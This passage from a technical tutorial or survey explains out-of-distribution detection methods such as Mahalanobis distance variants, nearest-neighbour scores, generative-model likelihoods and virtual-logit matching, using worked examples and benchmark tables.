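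Suppose a single class has its mean at the origin and variances of 9, 4 and 0.01 along three directions, so its standard deviations are 3, 2 and 0.1. The first two directions span the principal subspace, so the residual is the size of the third coordinate.

| Feature | Euclidean distance | Residual | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (15, 0, 0) | 15 | 0 | 225/9 = 25 |
| (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25/0.01 = 25 |
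| (0, 3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 9/4 = 2.25 |
| Typical training feature | 3.6 | 0.1 | 3 |

The features (15, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5) both lie five standard deviations from the mean, so they get the same Mahalanobis score of 25. If the training features are Gaussian, 95% of them score below 7.8, and a threshold at that value would flag both features. The residual test misses (15, 0, 0) because it lies inside the principal subspace, and Euclidean distance misses (0, 0, 0.5) because it is much closer to the mean than a typical training feature.

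All three tests accept (0, 3, 0), even if the image shows a class that wasn't in the training data. Reweighting the directions wouldn't help, because about 13% of ID features lie at least as far out along the second direction, and a detector strict enough to flag (0, 3, 0) would flag those too.

### Why the distance worked on house numbers

Kamoi and Kobayashi doubted that all classes share a covariance matrix. In a digit classifier with two-dimensional features, each class stretches out from the centre in its own direction, so a single matrix fits them badly. They wanted to know why the detector still worked.

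They first tested classification with a simple classifier, which reached 94.1% accuracy using all 512 principal components of a CIFAR-10 network's features and did equally well using only the first 9. Using components 10 to 512, it reached 20.5%, where guessing would give 10%. They had picked 9 arbitrarily, but it is also the largest number of directions that the means of ten classes can span.

They then tested detection with the partial Mahalanobis distance, which keeps only some of the terms in the sum. With house numbers as OOD data, the results were:

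| Distance | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Class-conditional, all 512 components | 93.92 |
| Class-conditional, components 1 to 9 | 88.09 |
| Class-conditional, components 10 to 512 | 94.05 |
| Marginal, all 512 components | 93.92 |
| Marginal, components 10 to 512 | 93.94 |
| Euclidean | 89.33 |

The marginal Mahalanobis distance ignores the classes. It measures the distance to the mean μ₀ of all training features, using their overall covariance matrix Σ₀:

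M₀(x) = (x − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (x − μ₀)

The marginal rows are more directly comparable to the classification experiment because they use the same components. For the class-conditional rows, Kamoi and Kobayashi subtracted the class means first, which changes the directions. In both sets of rows, the components that were nearly useless for classification detected house numbers as well as the full set.

So the distance worked here by relying on small-variance directions, much as the residual test does, rather than by measuring how well an image fits its class, which was the original motivation. However, this experiment used one network and one far-OOD set, and the result was different on near-OOD data.

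### The relative Mahalanobis distance

In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) used CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data. The OOD features lay farther out than the ID features in the 120 directions with the largest variance, but their distances were similar in the remaining directions. The full distance had an AUROC of 75.0%. Using only the top 76 directions raised the AUROC to 79.7%, and removing the top directions lowered it.

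Directions without signal make detection worse because they add random variation to the sum. Ren and colleagues showed this with simulated features of 1,024 entries. Only the first entry distinguished the classes, which had means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The OOD features were centred at −3 and 3 in that entry. The other 1,023 entries were noise with the same distribution for both classes and the OOD features.

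An OOD feature is 2 units, or eight standard deviations, from the nearest class mean, which adds about 64 to its squared distance. The noise entries add an average of about 1,023 to each squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 45 across inputs. This variation makes the gap of 64 hard to detect, and the AUROC was only 83.1%, although the first entry alone separates the groups almost perfectly.

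Their solution is the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the marginal distance:

RMD(x) = min_c M_c(x) − M₀(x)

In a noise direction, all classes have the same mean and the same variance as the full dataset, so the two distances contain nearly the same term, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In the informative direction, the full dataset has a variance of about 1.06, so an OOD feature at 3 scores roughly 64 − 9/1.06 ≈ 55, while ID features average about 0. The simulated AUROC rose to 100%. Up to a constant, the score is a likelihood ratio between a class Gaussian and a Gaussian fitted to all the data.

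The gains on real data were smaller and depended on how the network was trained. The table gives AUROC in percent. CLINC contains requests to a dialogue system, and its OOD data are requests that match none of the known intents. The genomics task separates unfamiliar bacteria from ten known classes.

| Task and network | Mahalanobis | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 74.9 | 81.0 |
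| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, trained from scratch | 88.5 | 89.7 |
| Genomics, trained from scratch | 53.1 | 69.0 |
| CLINC, pre-trained only | 75.5 | 92.0 |
| CLINC, fine-tuned | 97.9 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, fine-tuned vision transformer | 94.4 | 93.1 |

Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't help to separate the classes, which leaves little for the subtraction to cancel. In the genomics task, however, the relative distance still helped after fine-tuning. The plain distance's AUROC on that task fell from 66.2% to 53.1% between training steps 50,000 and 500,000, while classification accuracy on test data rose from 82.2% to 85.7%.

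The cancellation makes the relative distance less able to detect OOD features that depart from the training data only in directions that all classes share. Both distances then grow by about the same amount, so the relative distance barely changes. These shared directions include the ones in which Kamoi and Kobayashi found that house numbers stand out. The results in *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) are consistent with this explanation. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the relative distance improved FPR95 on near-OOD data from 75.5% to 64.6%, but worsened it on far-OOD data from 32.2% to 61.2%.

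Which directions matter also depends on the network, so a fixed rule about which to keep would fail on some networks. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, recomputed the distance for several networks using only the largest-variance directions or only the smallest. Some networks came close to their best FPR95 with a few of the largest-variance directions, while others needed most of the directions. One vision transformer, pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, got its best result mainly from the small-variance directions.

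### The effect of feature length

The plain Mahalanobis distance detects OOD inputs much better on some networks than on others, and better classifiers don't always make better detectors. Müller and Hein compared two transformers on NINCO, a set of OOD images for ImageNet that its creators checked for stray ID objects. SwinV2-B classified ImageNet images with 87.1% accuracy and had an FPR95 of 58.2%. A ViT-B/16 trained with "augreg", a tuned recipe of image augmentation and regularisation, had a lower accuracy of 84.5% but a much better FPR95 of 31.3%.

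Müller and Hein traced the difference to the method's assumptions that the features of each class are Gaussian and that all classes share a covariance matrix. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, the feature vectors of a class have nearly equal lengths, because the squared length sums hundreds of squared entries whose random variations mostly even out. Artificial features drawn from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B hardly varied in length. The real features varied much more, both within and between classes, and included far more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce.

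One test of the shared covariance matrix measures how much each class's variance deviates from the shared variance, averaged over all directions. A perfect match scores 0. SwinV2-B scored 0.26 and the augreg transformer scored 0.05.

These violations make the OOD score depend on the length of the feature. For SwinV2-B, long features got high OOD scores and short ones got low scores, whether they came from ID or OOD images. Müller and Hein then rescaled the OOD features without changing their direction. The detector flagged every OOD image when they doubled the features' length, and none when they halved it or shrank it further, all the way to zero.

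A detector can accept the zero vector even though the class means lie elsewhere, because ID features aren't close to their class means either. On the training data, the squared Mahalanobis distance from a feature to its own class mean averages exactly N, the number of feature entries, which is 1,024 for SwinV2-B. The threshold is roughly that size, and the detector accepts the zero vector if its squared distance to any class mean is below the threshold.

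This also explains why the detector fails on some very simple images. Images that are completely black or a single colour activate the network weakly and produce short features. In tests on 17 sets of simple synthetic images of this kind, the detector had an FPR95 of at least 10% on ten sets with SwinV2-B, and on 14 with a transformer trained by CLIP, a method that matches images with captions. For many networks, however, natural OOD photographs have longer features than ID images, so length alone is not a dependable sign of OOD data.

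### Mahalanobis++

The remedy is to divide each feature by its length before doing anything else:

x̂ = x / ‖x‖

The class means, covariance matrix and distances then all come from these normalised features. For SwinV2-B, the deviation between class variances and the shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12, and the features came closer to a Gaussian. False alarms also spread over more classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the plain distance wrongly flagged images from 634 of the 1,000 classes, and the normalised distance from 728. In the test with synthetic images, the three networks had failed on 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 sets without normalisation, and all three passed on every set with it.

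Müller and Hein compared the two versions on 44 ImageNet networks. The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over five OOD sets:

| Network | Plain | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 25.0 | 21.0 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 95.5 | 44.5 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| ViT-L/16, augreg | 21.0 | 23.9 |
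| Mean of all 44 | 42.5 | 34.9 |

Normalisation helped 41 of the 44 networks. The contrastively trained ResNet-50 accounts for a noticeable part of the mean improvement, but the other 43 still gain about 6.6 points on average. On NINCO alone, the mean fell from 53.8% to 42.9%. For eight networks trained on CIFAR-100, the mean fell from 52.5% to 44.1%. The relative distance gained less from normalisation on the ImageNet networks, going from 41.8% to 38.9%.

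The three exceptions are the ordinary ResNet-50 and two augreg transformers. The base-size augreg transformer's features already had similar lengths and a nearly Gaussian shape, so normalisation had little to correct. Fine-tuning seems to matter a lot, since normalisation cut FPR95 from 54.2% to 38.2% for another transformer with the same augreg pre-training but different fine-tuning. The ordinary ResNet-50 is harder to explain, because normalisation improved its near-OOD result from 75.5% to 65.4% but worsened its far-OOD result from 32.2% to 43.0%.

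Janiak and colleagues asked whether a network might do better with more or less normalisation. They replaced the division by length with

φ_β(x) = x / ‖x‖^β

where β = 0 leaves the feature unchanged and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. With β = 0.5, features of length 100 and 25 become features of length 10 and 5, so their ratio shrinks from 4 to 2. The best β varied widely between networks and OOD sets, and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length.

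They looked for a way to choose β without OOD data. Across networks, the distance worked better when the product of two ID measurements was low. The first is the local dimension, an estimate of how many directions the features vary in within a small neighbourhood. The second is how quickly the within-class variances fall from the largest to the smallest. To choose β, they computed this product for a range of β values and took the β at its most pronounced turning point, which is a maximum for some networks and a minimum for others. Choosing a maximum fits poorly with the finding that the distance works better when the product is low. Over 12 transformers, the mean FPR95 was 37.2% for the plain distance, 36.0% with ordinary normalisation (β = 1) and 35.3% with their choice of β, so most of the gain came from ordinary normalisation.

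### Directions with very small variance

Dividing by the variance makes the distance sensitive to errors in the smallest eigenvalues. In the three-direction example, suppose the third direction has a true variance of 0.01, but it is estimated as 0.0025 because there were too few training images. An ordinary feature at (0, 0, 0.1) would then score 4 instead of 1. With hundreds of such directions, the errors could outweigh the rest of the sum.

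The problem is severe when there are fewer training examples than feature entries, because the estimated variance is then exactly zero in some directions and Σ has no inverse. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) reports poor detection of unfamiliar requests to a dialogue system when the covariance matrix is estimated from only 60 examples. The paper instead uses robust estimators, which handle small samples better.

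Another approach, described in *COMBOOD* (2026), adds a constant C to every variance, so each term of the sum becomes yᵢ²/(λᵢ + C). With C = 0 this is the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, and with a very large C it ranks features almost as Euclidean distance does. The constant keeps tiny variances from inflating the distance, but it also hides deviations in those directions. With C = 1, the score of (15, 0, 0) from the example drops only from 25 to 22.5, while that of (0, 0, 0.5) drops from 25 to about 0.25.

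*ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) removes small-variance directions. It uses CLIP models that haven't been trained on the task. These models have many features that the task doesn't use, and dividing by their near-zero variances would magnify noise. ReMaD keeps only enough directions to cover 95% or 99% of the within-class variance, using a fixed rule to choose between the two. It beat both Euclidean distance and the full Mahalanobis distance in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the example, however, it would discard the third direction and so couldn't detect (0, 0, 0.5).

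Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, do the opposite and emphasise small-variance directions. They train an autoencoder, a small network that compresses each ID feature and then rebuilds it, and take the difference r between the original and the rebuilt feature. Instead of using the length of r, as feature reconstruction error does, MaRS computes the covariance matrix of these differences on ID data and scores a new input by

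S(x) = (u₁ᵀr)²/λ₁ + … + (u_Nᵀr)²/λ_N

where uᵢ and λᵢ are now the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of that matrix. The method needs no class labels, which helps in medicine, where labels are often scarce or uncertain.

In a test on microscope images of cells, OOD inputs had larger squared differences than ID inputs, and the OOD-to-ID ratio was 1.64 times as high in small-variance directions as in large-variance ones. Averaged over five tests on medical images, AUROC was 81.6% for the length of r, 85.0% for a flat principal-component residual, 85.3% for Mahalanobis++ and 86.0% for MaRS. The weighting clearly improved the autoencoder's score, but MaRS was only slightly better than the simpler methods. On skin lesions, even MaRS reached only 59.2%. It also did worse on features taken after the network's final normalisation layer. Di Salvo and colleagues attribute this to the layer evening out the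 variances that MaRS depends on.

ReMaD and MaRS were both tested on the same collection of microscope images, so differences in data alone don't explain their disagreement. They use different networks, and MaRS analyzes small variances only after the autoencoder has removed the main structure of the features. Small-variance directions could be noise in one setting and useful in the other, as the differences between networks in Janiak and colleagues' experiment would suggest.

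### Distances to the other classes

The standard score uses only the distance to the nearest class mean. Kim and Yoon (2026) noticed in *MahaVar* that the other distances also carry information. An ID feature usually lies close to one class mean and far from the others, while an OOD feature's distances to the class means tend to vary less.

Neural collapse gives an idealised version of this pattern. If every feature sits exactly on its class mean and all means are a distance K apart, the squared Euclidean distances from an ID feature are 0 once and K² for the other C − 1 classes. Their variance is

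(C − 1)K⁴ / C²

An OOD feature that is perpendicular to every class mean, measured from the overall mean, is equally far from all of them, so the variance of its distances to the class means is 0. Kim and Yoon prove that ID features still have the higher variance when collapse is incomplete, if OOD features are close enough to perpendicular. A near-OOD image whose feature points towards a class mean may not meet this condition. They also have a stronger result that doesn't need this condition, but it assumes that ID features deviate from their class means only within the span of the means, which they describe as an idealised limit.

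Their score starts from Mahalanobis++ and subtracts the variance, multiplied by a constant α:

S(x) = min_c M_c(x̂) − α · Var_c[M_c(x̂)]

Averaged over three ImageNet networks, FPR95 was 62.9% for the plain distance, 47.4% for Mahalanobis++ and 44.7% for MahaVar. The variance is useful only as a supplement, since on its own it had an AUROC of 59.9%. It added 0.3 points of AUROC on ViT-B and about 1.2 on each of the other two networks. ViT-B has too few feature dimensions for 1,000 class means to be equally spaced.

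Kim and Yoon chose α using OOD validation images, and for ImageNet these came from the same collection as one of the five test sets. That could inflate the results, although a variant without α did slightly better on ResNet-50, with an FPR95 of 40.0% compared with 41.3%. On CIFAR-10, MahaVar had an AUROC of 91.1%, compared with 91.8% for a detector that fits no Gaussian and only measures distances to stored training features.

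## Nearest neighbours and probability densities

The Mahalanobis distance describes the training data by class means and a shared covariance matrix, so it works poorly when the features don't fit that description. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a statistical test that rejected the hypothesis that the features of each class are normally distributed. Their detector stores the training features and measures how close a new feature is to them, without assuming that the features follow a particular distribution.

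### The k-nearest-neighbour test

The preparation stage has two steps:

1. Pass the training images through the network and collect their features.
2. Divide each feature by its length and store the results, z₁ to z_n, in a feature bank.

For each new input:

3. Compute its feature and divide it by its length to get z.
4. Compute the Euclidean distance from z to every feature in the bank.
5. Use the distance to the k-th nearest one as the OOD score: S(x) = r_k(z).

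Nearest-neighbour distance can detect outliers that the residual test and the Mahalanobis distance miss. This is easiest to see without dividing features by their length. In the earlier example of training features on a circle, both methods miss a feature at the centre, but it is 1 away from every stored feature, while features on the circle have much closer neighbours.

Dividing features by their length lowered average FPR95 by 61 points for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K with a contrastive loss, which pulls features of the same class together. ID features were longer than OOD features in this network, and distances between long vectors tend to be large, so ID features looked isolated without the division.

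The disadvantage is that the test can't detect a feature that is unusual only in its length. In the cat and dog example, (20, 20) is far from the training cats (4, 2) and (2, 4). After each feature is divided by its length, (20, 20) is 0.32 from each of them, closer than they are to each other (0.63).

### From distance to density

The distance to the k-th neighbour also gives an estimate of the probability density. The k nearest features make up a share k/n of the bank, and all of them lie within r_k of z. Normalised features with m entries lie on the surface of a sphere, which has m − 1 dimensions, so the region within r_k has a volume of about c · r_k^(m−1), where c is a constant. Dividing the share by the volume gives

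p(z) ≈ k / (n · c · r_k^(m−1))

With two-dimensional features, the surface is a circle and c is about 2. If n = 1,000 and k = 10, the density is 0.5 when r_k = 0.01 and 0.1 when r_k = 0.05. A larger distance always means a lower density, so flagging large distances is the same as flagging low densities.

The density estimate is hardly usable for ResNet-50 features, which have 2,048 entries, because increasing the distance by 1% divides the estimate by about 700 million. Sun and colleagues cite a result in which the error depends on the sum of (k/n)^(1/(m−1)) and 1/√k. For the full ImageNet-1K bank with k = 1,000, the first term is still above 0.99, so the result is little evidence that the estimate is accurate. The test may still work because real features vary mostly in far fewer than 2,048 directions.

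Sun and colleagues also prove that the test makes the same decisions as an optimal classifier that uses the estimated densities. The proof assumes that OOD features are spread evenly over the regions where ID features are rare, which describes near-OOD data poorly.

### Choosing k and the size of the bank

A small k makes the score depend on where a few training features happen to lie, while a large k widens the neighbourhood until it blurs local differences. The best k depends on the size of the bank. On ImageNet-1K it was 1,000 for the full bank and 10 for a random 1% of it, which is the same fraction of the bank in both cases.

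The small bank worked about as well as the full one on an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, with an average FPR95 of 54.3% compared with 54.7% for the full bank. At four bytes per number, the full bank takes up about 10.5 gigabytes and the small one about 105 megabytes. Searching the full bank raised the time per image from about 7 to 10 milliseconds, while searching the small one added no measurable time.

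The table gives FPR95 in percent for that network, with the full bank:

| OOD images | Energy | Mahalanobis | k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 55.7 | 97.0 | 59.8 |
| SUN (scenes) | 59.3 | 98.5 | 68.9 |
| Places | 64.9 | 98.4 | 78.2 |
| Textures | 53.7 | 55.8 | 10.9 |
| Mean | 58.4 | 87.4 | 54.7 |

The k-NN test has the best mean only because of its result on textures, and energy beat it on the other three sets. CoRP, the kernel PCA method, had a similar trade-off between textures and places. k-NN's large lead over the Mahalanobis distance may not carry over to other networks, since Müller and Hein got much better Mahalanobis results with a different ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, k-NN had a lower mean FPR95 than the Mahalanobis distance (29.2% compared with 37.9%) but did worse on three of the five OOD sets.

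### Extreme training features

A feature bank includes features from unusual training images, which can make OOD inputs look in-distribution. Suppose one feature entry lies between 0 and 2 for most training images but is 9 for a few. A new ID image with a value of 1 is 8 away from those few, while a near-OOD image with a value of 4 is only 5 away. In *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that extreme training features were closer to near-OOD features than to ID features.

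The FBE method limits the extreme values in the bank. For each feature entry j, it computes the mean μ_j and the distance d_j from the mean within which a chosen percentage of the training values fall. It then raises any stored value below μ_j − d_j to μ_j − d_j and lowers any above μ_j + d_j to μ_j + d_j. It does not change the features of new inputs. In the example, if the upper limit is 2, the stored 9s become 2s, which are 1 away from the ID image and 2 away from the OOD image.

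On iNaturalist, which was treated as near-OOD, FBE lowered the FPR95 of k-NN by 5.65 points, from 30.4%. It also lowered the FPR95 of NNGuide, a detector that combines neighbour distances with a classifier score, from 12.2% to 8.7%. FBE added about 4 seconds to the 258-second k-NN test run. The clipping percentage needs tuning, because clipping too many values removes useful information. FBE helped much less with a Mahalanobis-type detector, perhaps because that method already makes strong assumptions about the features.

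### Gaussian mixtures

Another way to get a density is to fit a formula to the features. The model behind the Mahalanobis distance is a Gaussian mixture, which adds up one Gaussian per class. With C equally common classes and a shared covariance matrix, its negative log density, doubled and without a constant, is

S(x) = −2 log[(1/C) Σ_c exp(−M_c(x)/2)]

where M_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c. This score is never below the smallest M_c and never more than 2 log C above it. For 1,000 classes the difference is at most 13.8, while squared distances for a ResNet-50 average about 2,048. The mixture density and the distance to the nearest class therefore rank most inputs almost identically.

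### Densities of whole images

Generative models can learn much more complicated densities, and researchers have mostly applied them directly to images. A normalising flow, for example, learns an invertible function f that turns an image x into a list of numbers z = f(x) with a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of the image is then

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

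The matrix J contains the derivatives of f, and its determinant measures how much f stretches or shrinks the space around x. Researchers call p(x) the likelihood of the image.

Flagging images that a density model assigns low likelihood seems the natural test for OOD inputs. Training raises the likelihood of the training images and, because a density must integrate to one, lowers it elsewhere. The model needs no class labels or OOD examples.

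Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that the test can fail completely. They trained Glow, a normalising flow, and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where lower values mean higher likelihood:

| Training data | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

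A Glow flow trained on CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers a higher log likelihood than CIFAR-10 test images. The average difference is about 3,300 bits per image, or 1.1 bits for each of the image's 3,072 values. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder showed the same reversal, and neither averaging five Glow models nor stopping training early helped. Yet a flow trained on CIFAR-10 doesn't generate house numbers. The reversal also doesn't occur when the datasets are swapped, since a model trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 images lower likelihood.

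House numbers receive higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images partly because their pixel values have roughly the same average but vary less around it. For example, under a Gaussian with variance 1, data with the same mean but a variance of 0.25 have an average log density 0.375 higher per dimension than the Gaussian's own samples, or 1,152 higher over 3,072 dimensions. Nalisnick and colleagues used the two datasets' variances to predict which would receive the higher likelihood from a simplified version of Glow, using what they call a crude approximation. They also confirmed that moving pixels towards mid-grey raises an image's likelihood.

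### High density without much probability

A region can have a high density but contain almost no probability, because probability is density multiplied by volume. For example, the squared length of samples from a standard Gaussian with d = 3,072 dimensions averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78, so their length is nearly always close to √3,072, or about 55.4. The density at the centre is e^1,536 times as high as at that length, but the central region is so small that samples practically never fall there.

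Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that the same thing happens in image models. If the Gaussian is centred on a plain grey image, that image has the highest density, but no sample looks like it. They therefore test whether an input belongs to the typical set, the region where nearly all samples fall:

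flag x if |−log p(x) − H| > ε

H is the average of −log p over the training data. ε is set by repeatedly drawing images from a validation set and calculating how far their average −log p is from H. The test flags likelihoods that are too high or too low, and can average over a batch of inputs.

This test detected several of the OOD sets on which plain likelihood had failed, but results for the same pair of datasets varied widely between generative models. The test also accepts any image whose likelihood falls in the usual range. House numbers have too high a likelihood, so adding some noise to them could bring them into that range.

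### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even the exact density would be unreliable for detecting anomalies, because it depends on the coordinates used to represent the data. If z = f(x) is another coordinate for the same data, its density is p(x) / |f′(x)|, so density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together.

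Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. Someone else might record x² or x³, from which x can always be recovered. The densities of the same two points are:

| Recorded quantity | Density at x = 0.1 | Density at x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x³ | 6.7 | 0.74 |

The first point looks like the outlier in one coordinate, and the second does in another. In the coordinate x², the density is the same everywhere, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can separate any points. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of points by density, in any number of dimensions. Cameras and image processing also change the coordinates when they transform brightness, for reasons unrelated to detecting outliers.

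The argument also applies to feature densities. Whitening features or dividing them by their length changes the representation, and this helps only if distances in the new one correspond better to differences that matter.

A ratio of two densities doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both by the same factor. The relative Mahalanobis distance is a ratio of this kind. But someone has to choose the second density, which amounts to guessing what OOD inputs look like.

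### Local intrinsic dimension

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, doubt that the choice of coordinates explains the reversal. They find it very plausible that no image belongs to both CIFAR-10 and the house numbers. The true CIFAR-10 density would then be close to zero on house numbers in any coordinates, and the model's density there would be wrong. Le Lan and Dinh had questioned this assumption in their earlier paper, because even slight noise in the pixels would make the two distributions overlap.

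Kamkari and colleagues explain the reversal by local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which one can move from a point and stay within the region where the model concentrates its probability. A circle in a plane has a local intrinsic dimension of 1 at every point. Simple images can vary in fewer ways, so their local intrinsic dimension tends to be lower.

Their argument starts from a model in three dimensions with two clusters. The ID cluster is a thin sheet, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 10⁻⁷. The OOD cluster is a thin thread, with standard deviations of 10⁻⁷, 1 and 10⁻⁷. (The numbers are for illustration.) Suppose the model draws only one sample in a million from the thread. The density at the centre of each cluster is proportional to its share of the samples divided by the product of its standard deviations:

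sheet: 1 / 10⁻⁷ = 10⁷

thread: 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻¹⁴ = 10⁸

The density is ten times as high on the thread, although samples almost never come from it. This also explains why the reversal happens in only one direction. A high density over a region with more dimensions than the training data would contain a lot of probability, so the model would generate images from it. The account doesn't explain why the model puts any density on house numbers. For that, Kamkari and colleagues point to earlier work showing that flows rely heavily on local pixel patterns, which house numbers share.

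Their detector flags an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its local intrinsic dimension is low. For a flow, they estimate the dimension by counting the directions in which small changes to z noticeably change the image. They use the training data to decide what counts as noticeable. The table gives AUROC in percent, with the training data named first. The last row is for a diffusion detector explained below.

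| Score | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | CIFAR-10 vs faces | FashionMNIST vs digits | House numbers vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, likelihood | 6.3 | 39.1 | 7.3 | 98.7 |
| Flow, likelihood and dimension | 93.6 | 65.5 | 95.1 | 98.7 |
| Diffusion, likelihood | 6.4 | 36.0 | 24.0 | 99.6 |
| Diffusion, likelihood and dimension | 94.4 | 64.8 | 91.2 | 99.6 |
| Diffusion, reconstruction | 87.6 | 63.0 | 97.0 | 98.4 |

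The gains are large, but these AUROCs are optimistic. The detector has two thresholds, and many pairs of thresholds give the same false alarm rate. The calculation uses whichever pair catches the most OOD images, which a user without OOD data couldn't identify. Choosing the pair this way also means the combined detector can never score below likelihood alone.

### What diffusion detectors measure

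A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and generates new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Its likelihood has the same problem as a flow's, so most diffusion detectors measure something else. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) credits the basic method to Graham and colleagues. It adds noise to an image at several levels, uses the model to remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. The model has learned to restore images like its training data, so it should restore OOD images less well. In Kamkari and colleagues' tests, this reconstruction error was far better than likelihood at recognising house numbers as OOD, though the method also relied on a separately trained network to compare images.

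Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) point out in *DUO* that a diffusion model may restore OOD images as well as ID images, or even better, so restoration quality doesn't always distinguish them. They add a second signal, the sensitivity of the features inside the denoising network. This raised average AUROC by about 6 points over the strongest earlier detectors and reduced the computation needed. *EigenScore* (2025) instead uses the covariance of the clean images that could have produced a noisy one, which reflects how uncertain the denoising is.

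*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) also compares noisy and denoised images, but measures the differences in several ways, including by pixels, structure and texture, at many noise levels. An outlier detector fitted to ID images then turns the measurements into one score. The OOD sets included altered ID images, such as flipped ones, which most benchmarks would count as ID. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the method, DISC, had an average AUROC of 82.6%, compared with 75.3% for reconstruction error alone and 84.2% for the Mahalanobis distance on a classifier's features. With ImageNet, DISC reached 74.0%, compared with 65.3% for the best classifier-based detector.

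DISC can also help identify the kind of shift. A small classifier trained on labelled examples of each ImageNet OOD set identified the right set 62.0% of the time from DISC's measurements, compared with 33.7% from the combined scores of ten ordinary detectors. DISC is slow because it has to run the denoising network at many noise levels for every image.

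## Combining the residual with class scores and distances

The energy score and the residual miss different inputs. Energy isn't affected by the part of a feature in the null space of the final layer's weights, so in the cat and dog example it doesn't separate the new image (8, −2) from the training cats. The residual doesn't measure how strongly a feature resembles any particular class, so it doesn't flag (0, 0), halfway between the cats and the dogs, even though both logits are zero there.

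Combining the residual with the energy score requires choosing their relative weight. OOD examples would help, but people who deploy a detector usually have none that resemble the OOD inputs it will later receive. Most combined detectors therefore set the weight using ID data.

### Virtual-logit matching

Wang and colleagues convert the residual into an extra logit, as if "none of the known classes" were one more class. Their method, virtual-logit matching (ViM), has three preparation steps:

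1. Move the origin of the feature space to o = −(Wᵀ)⁺b, where (Wᵀ)⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Wᵀ, a substitute for the inverse that exists for any matrix. The logits of the shifted feature x − o are then Wᵀ(x − o), with no constant.
2. Find the principal subspace of the shifted training features.
3. Compute the scale α, which is the mean of the largest logit over the training images divided by the mean length of their residuals.

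The shift in step 1 is usually exact when the network has at least as many feature entries as classes. Otherwise it gives the closest fit. For each new input:

4. Compute the length r(x) of the residual.
5. Multiply it by α to get the virtual logit.
6. Add the virtual logit to the C ordinary ones and apply softmax. The probability of the extra class is the OOD score:

ViM(x) = exp(αr(x)) / (Σⱼ exp(lⱼ) + exp(αr(x)))

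Suppose an input has logits of 10, 2 and 1, and α is 2. A residual of 4 gives a virtual logit of 8 and a ViM score of about 0.12. A residual of 8 gives a virtual logit of 16, well above the largest real logit, and a score of about 0.998.

The scale α makes the virtual logit as large, on average, as the largest real logit, so a typical training image scores about 0.5. The scores are therefore not probabilities that an input is OOD.

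The softmax also turns out to be unnecessary for ranking inputs. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(αr(x)) gives 1/ViM(x) − 1 = Σⱼ exp(lⱼ) / exp(αr(x)), and taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives

−log(1/ViM(x) − 1) = αr(x) − log Σⱼ exp(lⱼ) = αr(x) + E(x)

The left side increases with ViM(x), so ViM ranks inputs in the same order as the sum of the scaled residual and the energy. In the example, the two sums are 8 − 10 = −2 and 16 − 10 = 6.

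In the cat and dog example, the largest logit is 6 and the residual is √2 for every training point, so α is about 4.2. The sums are:

| Feature | Energy | Residual | Scaled residual plus energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cat (4, 2) | −6 | 1.4 | 0 |
| New image (8, −2) | −6 | 7.1 | 24 |
| Halfway point (0, 0) | −0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Far point (20, 20) | −40 | 0 | −40 |

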